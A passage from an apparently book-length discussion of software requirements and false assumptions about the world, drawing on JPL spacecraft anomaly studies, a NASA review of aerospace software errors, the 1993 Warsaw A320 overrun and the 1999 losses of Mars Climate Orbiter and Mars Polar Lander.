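Lutz and a JPL colleague, Inés Carmen Mikulski, later compared errors found in testing with errors found in flight. Their 2003 paper, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, uses 326 reports from integration and system testing of the Mars Exploration Rovers, two robots that NASA was about to launch. It compares these with 189 reports of the highest criticality from seven spacecraft already launched, including Galileo, the Saturn probe Cassini, and two that NASA had lost in 1999, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander.

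JPL calls the form used in flight an "incident/surprise/anomaly report". The operator describes what happened, an analyst investigates, and someone later records what the project did about it. Unlike bug reports, operators file these whenever the spacecraft does something they didn't expect, even if the software turns out to be right. The reports therefore also include cases in which the operator's expectations differed from the specification, and near misses in which a fault monitor or a lucky change of mode prevented a failure.

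To sort the reports, Lutz and Mikulski adapted a method from IBM called Orthogonal Defect Classification. It describes each anomaly by four attributes:

- **Activity:** what people were doing when it occurred, such as system testing or flight operations.
- **Trigger:** the condition that had to exist for it to surface, such as recovery from a fault.
- **Target:** what the project changed in response, such as the flight software or the written procedures.
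- **Type:** the particular change, such as a new algorithm or a missing procedure.

Both researchers classified every report separately and then discussed their disagreements. Two of the attributes, target and type, describe the repair rather than the cause, so counting software changes does not show how many faults were in the software. For example, when a damaged solar panel would not deploy, the engineers added a function to the flight software, so the target was software even though the hardware had broken.

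### Four ways of discovering a requirement

Lutz and Mikulski looked for combinations of target and type that indicated "requirements discovery", meaning that people had learned of a new requirement or learned something new about an existing one. They found the same four mechanisms in testing and in flight.

| What people discovered, and what they did | Test reports (of 326) | Critical flight reports (of 189) |
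|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement; they changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| An unexpected interaction; they changed a procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Their own confusion; they changed the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Their own confusion; they changed nothing | 22 | 4 |
| Total | 65 (20%) | 25 (13%) |

**Missing requirements** found in testing mostly concerned timing or start-up at the interface between two parts. One component had to wait for a motor to complete its first move, but the requirements did not include this. Of the eleven cases found in flight, seven involved rare events and four involved hardware that had failed or had unexpected limitations. In one rare event, an outflow of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, which then had difficulty determining its position. The engineers then required the software to tolerate a temporary loss of vision.

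In the model's terms, this is an addition to S, although JPL calls it a new requirement. R did not change, because people had always wanted the spacecraft to be able to determine where it was. The old S was enough to secure R only while the view stayed clear. The engineers had relied on that fact about the world, perhaps without ever writing it down. Neither narrow validation nor verification would have exposed the problem.

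Some anomalies came from unexpected interactions. One spacecraft had trouble when two data streams were sent at once. The project team realised that only one should ever be sent at a time and wrote a procedure to ensure this. On another spacecraft, new software was loaded into memory that was still in use, and the spacecraft performed an orbit-lowering manoeuvre twice instead of once. This problem was also addressed with a procedure.

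Changing a procedure avoids the cost and risk of altering complex flight software. It also moves part of the work from S to W, because the satisfaction argument now assumes that operators will follow the procedure every time. Sometimes they don't, and several flight reports are classified as "procedures not followed". The assumption also becomes less reliable over time. On a mission to Mars that lasts months, the people who wrote the procedure are probably still there to explain it, but a flight to Saturn takes seven years before the scientific work begins, and staff leave. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) therefore advise projects to put a new requirement into the software if a mistake would have severe consequences.

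In the remaining cases, the software behaved correctly but confused people. A tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off, expecting it to reject them, but the unit carried them out when it restarted, as specified. On one instrument, "deploy" meant closing the cover and "stow" meant opening it. In flight, operators misunderstood what a command would do, and the battery lost power.

In such a case, the answer to both of Boehm's questions can be "yes", since the software meets S and S may be exactly what the mission needs. But the operator has a false belief about the machine. The requirements researchers van Lamsweerde and Letier had already listed "wrong belief" among the obstacles that can keep a system from its goals, and divided it into six kinds. Lutz and Mikulski found four of these in the flight reports: outdated information, confused information, forgotten information and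 wrong inference. They proposed a further kind for a case in which a flight rule was available but nobody used it.

Projects often closed reports of testers' confusion without changing anything, sometimes because the situation could not arise again. Lutz and Mikulski think this wastes a warning, since operators may make the same mistake during flight, when it could endanger the spacecraft. They don't know how often that happens. To find out, a project would have to leave known confusions uncorrected until after launch, and they say none has offered to do so.

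### How much the counts can carry

Four fifths of the test reports and 87% of the critical flight reports involved none of these mechanisms, so they fall outside the table. Even among reports that led to a change in the flight software, missing requirements accounted for only 35 of 160 in testing (22%) and 11 of 44 in flight (25%). Of the 44 changes in flight, 15 corrected only the code and another nine corrected only the logic of the design, which are the kinds of error that ordinary verification is meant to find.

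The two columns also do not show that discoveries become rarer after launch, because the test column covers every available report from one project, while the flight column covers only the most critical reports from seven. When Lutz and Mikulski enlarged the set of test reports to 463, the share fell from 20% to 17% (80 reports). The reports also omit any surprise that nobody noticed or wrote down.

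All the data come from a single laboratory, and the two researchers who proposed the four mechanisms also decided which reports fitted them. Neither worked on the systems, which helps, but other researchers might have classified the reports differently. They cite Lauesen and Vinter, who studied 200 defect reports from the first months after a product's release and found that about half involved requirements, with missing requirements the most frequent cause. The share evidently varies a good deal with the product and with what counts as a requirements problem. The JPL figures are good evidence that such failures recur in carefully engineered systems, but I would not apply the percentages to other fields.

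### Whether anyone could have written them sooner

In a 1992 classification, Harker, Eason and Dobson divided emergent requirements into "mutable" ones, which respond to a change in the environment, and those that are "emergent" in a narrower sense, which people recognise as they come to understand the possible scenarios better. The two kinds are hard to distinguish on spacecraft.

Lutz and Mikulski (2003), in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examine the eleven requirements found to be missing during flight. To their surprise, all eleven were additions rather than corrections to wrong requirements. The circumstances behind them were subtle, rare or unexpected.

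Some of these depended on events that nobody could have described beforehand. How the software had to handle the damaged solar panel depended on how the panel was damaged, and a spacecraft can break in a great many ways. A larger example, not among the eleven, is Deep Space 1. Its star tracker, the instrument that determined which way the spacecraft was pointing, failed in November 1999, and the engineers reprogrammed the onboard camera to take its place. They could hardly have written such software in advance for every instrument that might fail.

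Other cases look easier to foresee. On one spacecraft, two redundant units both failed, the message queue overflowed and the computer restarted. The engineers presumably knew that either unit could fail and that the queue had a limit, but nobody had connected the two facts. On another, after the software switched off a failed component, an analyst saw that the two remaining ones might fail in a worse way, and that the software would then need to switch the first one back on. This reasoning came only after a real failure, but it doesn't seem to depend on anything that happened in flight.

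The debris requirement was partly foreseeable. Nobody could have been expected to predict that particular outflow, but engineers could have required the spacecraft to survive a temporary loss of vision, whatever the cause, without predicting debris. Whether a requirement was foreseeable depends partly on how generally it is stated. General requirements add work, because engineers must design and test for causes that may never occur.

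Discoveries made in testing were more often avoidable. In an earlier paper on the rovers, Lutz and Mikulski (2003) often traced them to communication difficulties and subtle interface problems. Somebody who knew how the motor behaved could presumably have told the team whose component had to wait for it. One finding was described in its test report as the "rediscovery" of a requirement. In all four in-flight cases of confusion that were left alone, operators also noted that the same misunderstanding could arise on future spacecraft. What people learn on one mission can therefore be ordinary knowledge on the next, if the project keeps it where others will find it.

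Lutz and Mikulski find it difficult to see how changes to the development process could readily have prevented the eleven cases, but they still recommend thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning. One of the 189 reports supports this recommendation. A valve leaked, and the operators closed it with a command that engineers had prepared for an overpressure emergency. Because someone had planned for that emergency, the leak revealed no missing requirement. Problems that engineers prevent rarely appear in counts like these, so we can't use the counts to work out what share of such problems engineers already prevent.

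### Missing code in six decades of incidents

A later NASA review, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024), started from disasters and close calls. It collected 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and could, in hindsight, have been written differently. Of these, 31 involved spacecraft, eight involved launch vehicles, eight involved aircraft, and the other eight involved missiles, medical devices and commercial systems.

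Prokop judged that additional code could have averted 22 of the 55 incidents (40%). These included cases of missing requirements, unexpected inputs and incomplete models of the physical world. Only ten incidents (18%) were programming errors in the traditional sense, such as a mistyped keyword or two processes interfering with each other's timing. None came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system.

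One of the 22 occurred in 2007, when F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment and their computers crashed. Somebody could have written a requirement that the software's calculations account for the date line. Prokop wonders whether that is realistic, or whether a test under real flight conditions would have been a better way to find the fault, because written requirements are in practice much less detailed than such cases would need. On this view, the 40% does not measure carelessness in writing requirements.

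Prokop also judged nine incidents to be "unknown-unknowns", meaning that the project could not have discovered the problem with reasonable effort. All nine are among the 22 with missing code. In the other 13, somebody could reasonably have known that the system needed the missing code.

Prokop stresses that these judgements are subjective, and some are open to dispute. Prokop counts the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as an unknown-unknown, although they began with faulty input from a sensor and sensors are known to fail. The 1996 loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is not counted as missing code, although the software had no code to check that a number would fit before converting it into a format that was too small. Each incident accounts for almost two percentage points, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the 40% figure.

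The figure is higher than the 25% of in-flight software changes that came from missing requirements at JPL, but the two figures measure different things. Prokop's question about additional code is looser than Lutz and Mikulski's test for a new requirement, and the collection contains only incidents serious enough to have been well documented. Missing requirements may still be more common among the worst failures, as the Voyager and Galileo errors suggest.

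Such failures are also hard to catch in operation. In 47 of the 55 incidents, the software kept running but produced wrong output, so a monitor that only checks whether the computer is running would not have detected the failure. Prokop judged that restarting the computer would have solved the problem in only four cases.

Spare computers do not help if they all run the same program. Writing a second program independently helps less than one might hope. In an experiment that Prokop cites, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson compared several programs written to one specification and found that they failed together substantially more often than if their failures had been independent. Prokop concludes that a backup should begin from different requirements. Two teams working from the same S also inherit any false assumptions in it, however carefully each team verifies its own program.

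## Warsaw 1993: an aircraft that did not know it had landed

The best-known accident attributed to a false assumption in a specification is the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The Airbus A320, arriving from Frankfurt with 64 passengers and six crew, ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an earth bank. One pilot and one passenger died. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) follows the landing second by second.

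### Thirty-four seconds on the runway

A cold front was crossing the airport as the aircraft approached. Crews who had just landed reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower told them the wind was from 160 degrees at 25 km/h, which on that runway meant a headwind of about 9 knots and a crosswind from the right. But the tower's figures were four minutes old, and the wind was shifting behind the aircraft. The flight recorder showed a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, above the operating limit of 10.

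The pilot banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and the right main wheels touched first.

| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right main wheels touch | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 3 | Nose wheel touches | 1,028 m | 164 knots |
| 4 | Pilots select full reverse thrust | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 9 | Left main landing gear registers contact | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
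| 11 | Ground spoilers fully up | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 12 | Thrust reversers start to move | 1,756 m | 144 knots |
| about 13 | Wheel brakes start to work | 1,830 m | 136 knots |
| 14 | Full reverse thrust | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 31 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |
| 34 | Aircraft hits the bank | 90 m past the end | 58 knots |

The A320 has three means of slowing down on the ground, and each had its own condition for working:

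- **Ground spoilers** are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. They rose only if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots.
- **Thrust reversers** direct engine thrust forwards. They deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
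- **Wheel brakes** needed the wheels on both legs to be turning fast enough. The report gives the threshold as 72 knots in one place and as 80% of a computed reference speed in another.

For nine seconds the left shock absorber did not carry enough load. The two conditions together required 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, but at that speed the wings were still supporting most of that weight. The pilot pressed the brakes, but they did nothing, so he asked the other pilot to help. Neither could override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

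### Jackson's derivation

Michael Jackson, Zave's co-author, analysed the A320's braking logic in a 1995 book. As van Lamsweerde retells it, the accident might have resulted from a wrong belief about aircraft wheels that somebody used in a correct derivation. In the letters of the model:

- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- W1: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
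- W2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors send pulses.

To derive R, we first use W1 to replace "the wheel sensors send pulses" in S with "the wheels are turning", so reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheels are turning. We then use W2 to replace "the wheels are turning" with "the aircraft is moving on the runway", which gives R. Each step swaps two statements that are true in exactly the same situations under W, so R holds whenever W1, W2 and S all hold.

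Then the aircraft lands on a flooded runway. The tyres cannot squeeze out the water beneath them, so they slide on it without turning, which pilots call aquaplaning. The sensors correctly send no pulses, and the software correctly withholds reverse thrust. S and W1 are true, but W2 is false, so R fails. *5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides on software dependability, uses Warsaw to illustrate an argument that is "logical but unsound".

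W2 can fail in two ways, which are not equally dangerous. The wheels might not turn when the aircraft is on the runway, so the pilots lose reverse thrust, or they might turn while it is in the air, so the pilots could get reverse thrust in flight. A designer who is more afraid of the second error will choose a stricter condition, which makes the first more likely.

### The real aircraft's logic

The reversers on the real A320 depended on the load on the main legs, not on wheel pulses. Daniel Jackson (2009) repeats the wheel-pulse version in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* and adds that it is simplified. In the real aircraft, the counterpart of W2 is that both main legs carry at least 6,300 kg if and only if the aircraft is on the runway. This failed because the aircraft came down fast and on one side. Aquaplaning affected the wheel brakes, not the reversers, and may have kept the spoilers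 from rising on their second condition, wheel speed. The Main Commission thought that aquaplaning probably began at touchdown. It was worst over the last 180 metres, where deceleration fell by about 30%.

The corrected argument still has a valid derivation and a false premise, so Michael Jackson's point holds. The real logic also raises the question of what "on the runway" means, which the simple version hides. Three seconds after first contact, the right wheels and the nose wheel were down and the aircraft was leaning by less than one degree. The left wheels may have been brushing the surface. The commission wrote that the crew had a "false impression" that both main legs were down, which would mean that the sensors were right and the pilots were wrong. But the wings were still producing lift, which spoilers are meant to remove. The spoilers stayed retracted because there was too little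 weight on the wheels, and extending them would have helped to add that weight.

Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, proposes that engineers remove this kind of vagueness by writing down, for every basic term in a requirement, a rule for recognising the thing in the world. "Mother", for instance, might mean "genetic mother", which excludes stepmothers. To write a rule for "on the runway", somebody would have had to decide whether an aircraft with only one main leg on the ground qualified.

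### Stand-ins for what a machine cannot sense

No sensor directly detects whether an aircraft is on the runway, so the designers had to use a measurable proxy, just as the allergy field was a proxy for the allergy in the hospital example. W must then include the claim that the proxy corresponds to being on the runway.

Michael Jackson gives an example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. An indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator detected only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. The mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "shut" meant.

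van Lamsweerde describes an invented car whose handbrake should release itself when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. But air conditioning also makes the engine speed up. On a hot day the handbrake could let go while the driver was sitting still. Here the stand-in is present without the thing it stands for, the reverse of what happened at Warsaw.

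False assumptions also differ in what would make them true. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes properties that follow from natural laws, hypotheses that usually hold but need not, and expectations about what people will do. "Both legs are loaded when the aircraft is on the runway" is a hypothesis that someone could easily mistake for a law. It also depends on an expectation that pilots will put both legs down firmly and at about the normal speed. A company can train people to meet an expectation, but it has to test a hypothesis about water or wings.

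The 1997 paper also settles a difficulty in the story of the nurses who stopped asking about allergies once the agent had arrived. In the 1997 version, W must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is working in it. The engineers' claim about the records was therefore false, because they had failed to predict what the nurses would do. (In all these cases the designers hold the false belief, though an AI system can also hold one of its own, as Claude did in misconfigured security tests in 2026.)

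### The five questions at Warsaw

Preventing reverse thrust in flight was a sound goal. The encyclopedia article *Thrust reversal* notes that using it in flight has caused fatal accidents. Whether the requirement should have had an exception for emergencies is debatable, and the commission later asked Airbus to consider one.

The system also met its specification, as far as the investigation shows. The commission found the aircraft serviceable and did not find that the software departed from its design. The spoilers and reversers began to work within about three seconds of the left landing gear registering contact.

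The answer to the third question, whether W was true, is clearly no. The fourth question is whether W and S yielded R. They did if the designers assumed that both legs would be loaded. If the designers assumed only that an aircraft on the ground rests on its wheels, which is true, their mistake was to infer from this a load of 6,300 kg on each leg. The accident report does not reproduce their reasoning, so we can't tell from it which assumption they made.

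The manuals were also inconsistent. Lufthansa's let pilots add up to 20 knots in windshear and keep the extra speed until just before touchdown, while Airbus's allowed 15. Lufthansa's manual warned that excess speed could lengthen the landing roll by about 25%, but its tables gave pilots no way to work out the distance they would need, even though they included corrections for much smaller effects, such as air pressure. The weather office's readings also reached the tower late.

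### The crew, the wind and the earth bank

The commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after they received the windshear information, and said that design features and gaps in the manual had also affected what they did. Both the crew and the braking logic got the conditions wrong, but the crew had better information. Their instruments displayed the tailwind, and they talked about the change in the wind, but they did not act on it. They had also switched off the weather radar. When they touched down far along the runway at high speed, they could still have taken off again.

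Leyman (1996) complained in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that arguments about the accident usually lacked the figures needed to tell whether an effect was important, especially an effect of software. The commission's data allow a rough estimate of how much the logic mattered. Between the left leg's contact and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of 1.92 m/s². At a steady deceleration a, an aircraft moving at speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a).

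| Case | Slowing begins at | Ground speed then | Aircraft would stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened, with no bank in the way | 1,525 m | 154 knots | 3,160 m |
| Both legs register at first contact | 770 m | 170 knots | 2,760 m |
| Same delay, normal landing speed and no wind | 1,525 m | 130 knots | 2,690 m |

The runway was 2,800 metres long, so either change alone might have kept the aircraft on it. The margins, about 40 and 110 metres, are too small to rely on, since the deceleration would not have been constant. But the estimate suggests that both the delay and the speed mattered. A ground speed of 154 knots instead of 130 lengthens the stopping distance by 40%, which is also the commission's figure.

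Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, objected to singling out any one cause. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) turned the commission's report into a graph in which an arrow from one event to another means the second would not have happened without the first. They concluded that the report's statement of causes omits fundamental factors that the body of the report mentions. *Accident analysis why because analysis* includes a version of the graph in which the delayed spoilers and reversers form one branch. Other branches lead to aquaplaning, to the crew's training and Lufthansa's procedures (both with question marks), and to the earth bank, which the airport authority had built for radio equipment.

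The commission's short statement of causes leaves out the bank past the runway, although its findings and recommendations mention it. The pilot died from the impact with the bank. The collision also broke the fuel tanks, and the passenger died from the smoke of the fire that followed. Without the bank, the aircraft would have needed a few hundred metres of clear ground there to stop, and perhaps nobody would have died.

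Ladkin's analysis rules out the popular story that a computer caused the crash. The assumption about the landing gear remains on the graph, however, because the delay would not have occurred without it. Warsaw therefore shows that a false W can contribute to a fatal accident even when the software meets its specification, but it is not evidence that false assumptions matter more than other causes.

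The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency control that would deploy the spoilers and reversers regardless of the sensor readings, and to consider allowing more reverse power. It recommended that Lufthansa add corrections for extra speed to its landing tables, and that the Polish authorities improve weather reporting and describe the embankment in their published information for pilots. An emergency control would have helped this crew, but it would have relied on pilots' fallible judgment of whether they had landed instead of on an assumption about shock absorbers.

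Airbus has since worked on using landing aircraft to sense the state of the runway, so that it is partly measured rather than assumed. Airbus' *Using aircraft as sensors to prevent runway overrun* (2024) traces that work to a different accident, in Chicago in 2005, when an aircraft slid off a snow-covered runway that was slipperier than expected.

### Tests that would have passed

Suppose that, before the accident, testers had run the A320's software on the conditions of the Warsaw landing, with the right leg loaded, less than 6,300 kg on the left leg, and full reverse thrust selected. The specification required the reversers to stay shut in those conditions, and they would have stayed shut, so the testers would have recorded a pass.

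More tests of the same sort would only have produced more passes. Daniel Jackson reports that testers need about 5,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than one input in a thousand. But a test fails only when the program departs from the expected result, and at Warsaw the expected result was itself wrong.

A simulator helps only if its makers did not share the designers' belief that wheels always turn on a runway. If they did, the simulated wheels will turn however much simulated rain falls. In trials with a real aircraft on a wet runway, testers need no specification to see whether it stops. But they would still have had to think of trying a fast landing on one leg with a tailwind.

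The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to include what is in effect a satisfaction argument in their evidence that a system is dependable. Daniel Jackson uses the Warsaw accident to argue for the same practice. He thinks engineers often state requirements in terms close to the software because this is easier, or because the division of labour keeps programmers away from the wider system. If the A320's requirement had referred to the aircraft being on the ground, somebody would have had to claim that the sensor reading meant the same thing, and others might have questioned that claim. Any pilot could have pointed out that crosswind landings often begin on one leg. It is less certain that this would have led anyone to expect a nine-second delay.

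## Two Mars losses in 1999: parts that did not fit together

The false assumption at Warsaw was about landing gear on a runway, but engineers can also make false assumptions about parts of their own system built by people they could have asked. In 1999 NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars within about ten weeks, and in both cases one team had probably relied on a false assumption about another team's work. Mars Climate Orbiter was meant to study the planet's weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander, which was meant to look for water ice near the south pole. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built both in Denver and operated them in flight, while JPL managed the project and did the navigation. A program on the orbiter project violated a written specification, whereas the lander's software appears to have met its specification.

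### The wrong unit in the navigators' file

The orbiter kept its orientation by changing the speed of spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel tended to turn the spacecraft slowly, and the wheels sped up to resist. Every so often, the spacecraft fired small thrusters so that it could slow the wheels down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know how strong each push was.

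A program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to a file for JPL's navigators. An interface specification set the file's format and required impulse to be in newton-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1. The navigation software followed the specification and treated the number as newton-seconds, so it accounted for only 22% of the actual impulse. The orbiter's own computer did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

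The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The navigators thought the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, a spacecraft already at Mars. But Mars Global Surveyor had symmetrical solar panels, while the orbiter's panel was on one side, so sunlight twisted the orbiter more. The orbiter's engineers had planned to flip it by 180 degrees every day to cancel out the twisting, but later decided this was unnecessary, and the navigators did not learn of the change.

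Most of the unrecorded push was at right angles to the line between the Earth and the spacecraft. The navigators could directly measure only motion along that line, from the Doppler shift of the radio signal, so their measurements missed most of the error as it built up. The push brought the orbiter closer to Mars than they had calculated.

| When | Lowest altitude on the first pass over Mars |
|---|---|
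| 8 September 1999, target of the last planned course correction | 226 km |
| Estimates in the week after the correction on 15 September | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival on 23 September | as low as 110 km |
| Calculation after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The orbiter needed an altitude of at least 80 km to survive. It fired its main engine on time, passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and never reappeared. Either the atmosphere destroyed it or it flew through into an orbit around the Sun.

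The final altitude figure is 169 km below the target. If the error grew in proportion to the number of thruster firings, and the thrusters had fired only as often as the navigators expected, the same mistake in units would have lowered the orbiter's path by only 12 to 17 km, and it would have passed safely above 200 km. This rough estimate suggests that the mistake in units alone might not have destroyed the spacecraft. NASA named that mistake as the single root cause, which it defined as the first controllable mistake in the chain of events, and also listed eight contributing causes.

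### Why verification missed it

A tester who calculated the impulse of one thruster firing by hand in newton-seconds and compared it with the value in the file would have found that they differed by a factor of 4.45. This is simple verification. It required no new insight about Mars or the spacecraft, and the document to verify against already existed.

The board found that the programmers and testers had not used the specification properly. It saw no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end, and could not establish whether an independent team had checked it. In its second report, in March 2000, NASA added that the inexperience of the development team was a key factor in the mistake, and that the project had not identified which parts of the ground software were critical to the mission. Perhaps nobody expected that an error in a program that recorded small pushes could destroy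 the spacecraft.

The error could also have been caught during the flight. For the first four months the file had so many format errors that the navigators couldn't use it, so they modelled the firings themselves from emails that told them when each one happened. In April 1999 they began using the file with its format corrected, and within a week they could see that it understated the effect of the firings. They pursued the problem by email instead of filing one of JPL's incident/surprise/anomaly reports, which would have obliged somebody to resolve it. They also didn't know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending back its own figures for the firings. Comparing these with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

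Estimates that used only Doppler data kept giving a lower path, and nobody resolved that discrepancy either. Shortly before arrival the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but had not prepared or tested one. Four days after the loss, the navigators took their discrepancies to the spacecraft engineers, and two days later the project had found the explanation.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, told reporters that people make mistakes all the time and that the systems for catching those mistakes had failed. That is a fair description of the orbiter's loss, but it fits the lander's less well because several of the lander's checks worked as intended.

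### A touchdown signal at 1,500 metres

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It was designed to descend by parachute, unfold its three legs at about 1,500 metres, then drop away from the parachute and land using its engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over. Each leg therefore carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground, and a signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines.

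The jolt of unfolding could also set off the sensors briefly. JPL's *Report on the Loss of Mars Polar Lander / Deep Space 2* (2000) concludes that such a signal probably caused the loss. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two consecutive touchdown readings as a landing. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never covers two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. Between those limits, a signal of d milliseconds covers two readings with probability (d − 10)/10 if its timing is random, which is 20% for a 12-millisecond signal. If each of the three legs gave an independently timed 12-millisecond signal, the chance that at least one would register as a landing is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

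In practice, the false signals were often longer. Engineers later took a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, and unfolded its legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 7.3 to 26.5 milliseconds, and both times the signal from at least one leg lasted more than 20 milliseconds. Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors tripped in four of five tests on the 2001 lander.

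The software could not stop the engines until the radar showed an altitude of 40 metres, so a false signal at 1,500 metres should have been harmless. At 40 metres the software also checked the sensors and marked as failed any that was giving two touchdown readings in a row, but it had already stored the result of the earlier false signal.

| Moment | Sensor reads | Stored result | Sensor marked as | Shutdown allowed? |
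|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | No touchdown | Good | No |
| Legs unfold, about 1,500 m | Contact, twice | Touchdown | Good | No |
| Legs have settled | No contact | Touchdown | Good | No |
| Radar shows 40 m | No contact | Touchdown | Good | Yes, so the engines stop |

The sensor passed the check because it was working properly by then, about a minute after the legs had unfolded. The software could now act on the touchdown signal it had already stored.

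At 40 metres the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Without thrust, and with Martian gravity at 3.7 m/s², it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or 21.6 metres per second. JPL gives about 22, compared with a planned 2.4, so the lander would have hit with roughly 84 times the planned energy. For the 2001 lander, engineers corrected the fault by adding one line of code that cleared the stored result before each new test of the readings.

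### A probable cause without flight data

Nobody observed any of this, because the project had decided to save money by having the lander send no measurements during its descent, and it sent nothing afterwards. The board expressed "little doubt" about the cause but acknowledged that it had no flight data to confirm it. It considered 33 possible failures and classed seven as plausible, including a loss of control during the descent, ground too steep or rough to land on, and a parachute draped over the lander.

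NASA also lost the two small Deep Space 2 probes, which had travelled with the lander and were to fall to the surface separately. An early shutdown of the lander's engines cannot explain their loss. If the lander had failed to separate from the stage that carried it to Mars, the probes would have stayed attached too, and that one fault would explain all three losses. The board could not rule this out, but thought it unlikely because the separation circuits had worked in tests before launch.

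The software flaw is much more certain than its role in the loss. During a test of the 2001 lander, an engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it on noticing the mistake, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway. If the 1999 lander survived until its engine-powered descent, its engines probably shut down too early as well.

### How the protection got lost

Under the project's system-level requirements, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was to keep the load on the processor constant, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. However, "use of the touchdown sensor data shall not begin" until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40 metres. JPL found that this clause was meant to guard against failed sensors and brief false signals,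 but its wording mentioned neither.

Engineers then carried these requirements over into the specification from which the programmers worked, and left that clause out. What remained required the software to do four things:

- read all three sensors 100 times a second;
- be able to do so whether or not it was yet allowed to declare a landing;
- on receiving that permission, mark as bad any sensor that indicated touchdown on two consecutive readings;
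- declare a landing on two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor.

The program arguably met every item. It had received two consecutive readings, the sensor was good, and the last item set no limit on how old the readings could be.

Including the missing clause might not have prevented the fault. A programmer could argue that storing a reading is not "using" it, provided the engines keep running down to 40 metres. JPL therefore says only that the omission may have led to the fault, though it thinks a test of the clause could have exposed the problem. A clearer requirement would have been that no reading taken above 40 metres may affect the decision to stop the engines.

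Some engineers knew about the false signals. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had produced one. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line without taking that result into account, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. The board could not establish where the information had stopped being passed on. It suggested that a systems engineer who heard of the signals might have believed the 40-metre clause already dealt with them. Anyone who had read only the system-level requirements would have had good reason to think so.

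### The leg test and the software test

The legs unfolded and held as they should, so they passed their own qualification tests, which the board later judged adequate. The software passed a test in which one sensor was stuck in the "touchdown" position. It marked that sensor as bad, ignored it, and stopped the engines when the other sensors detected the real landing. This result gave the engineers some confidence in the program, but they did not test a signal that came and went. *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss*, an entry in NASA's collection of lessons learned, notes that neither the software requirements nor any of the test plans called for such a check.

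On 4 June 1998 the engineers did test the parts together, unfolding the legs on the actual spacecraft with the touchdown code running. The software detected no touchdown. Technicians then pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing, and the software still detected nothing, because an error in a drawing had led them to wire the sensors wrongly. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and this time the software detected a touchdown, but they didn't repeat the unfolding. The miswired sensors could not have triggered a false touchdown when the legs unfolded, so the absence of one was no evidence that the legs and the software worked together.

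### An assumption that nobody owned

The notation of the satisfaction argument can describe the lander's failure. Let S be the specification for the whole landing system, which requires the engines to stop promptly at touchdown and not before. In simplified terms, the engineers had divided S between two parts.

- **S1, for the legs:** when a foot touches the ground, its sensor signals touchdown.
- **S2, for the software:** once the radar has shown 40 metres, the engines stop as soon as there have been two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor.

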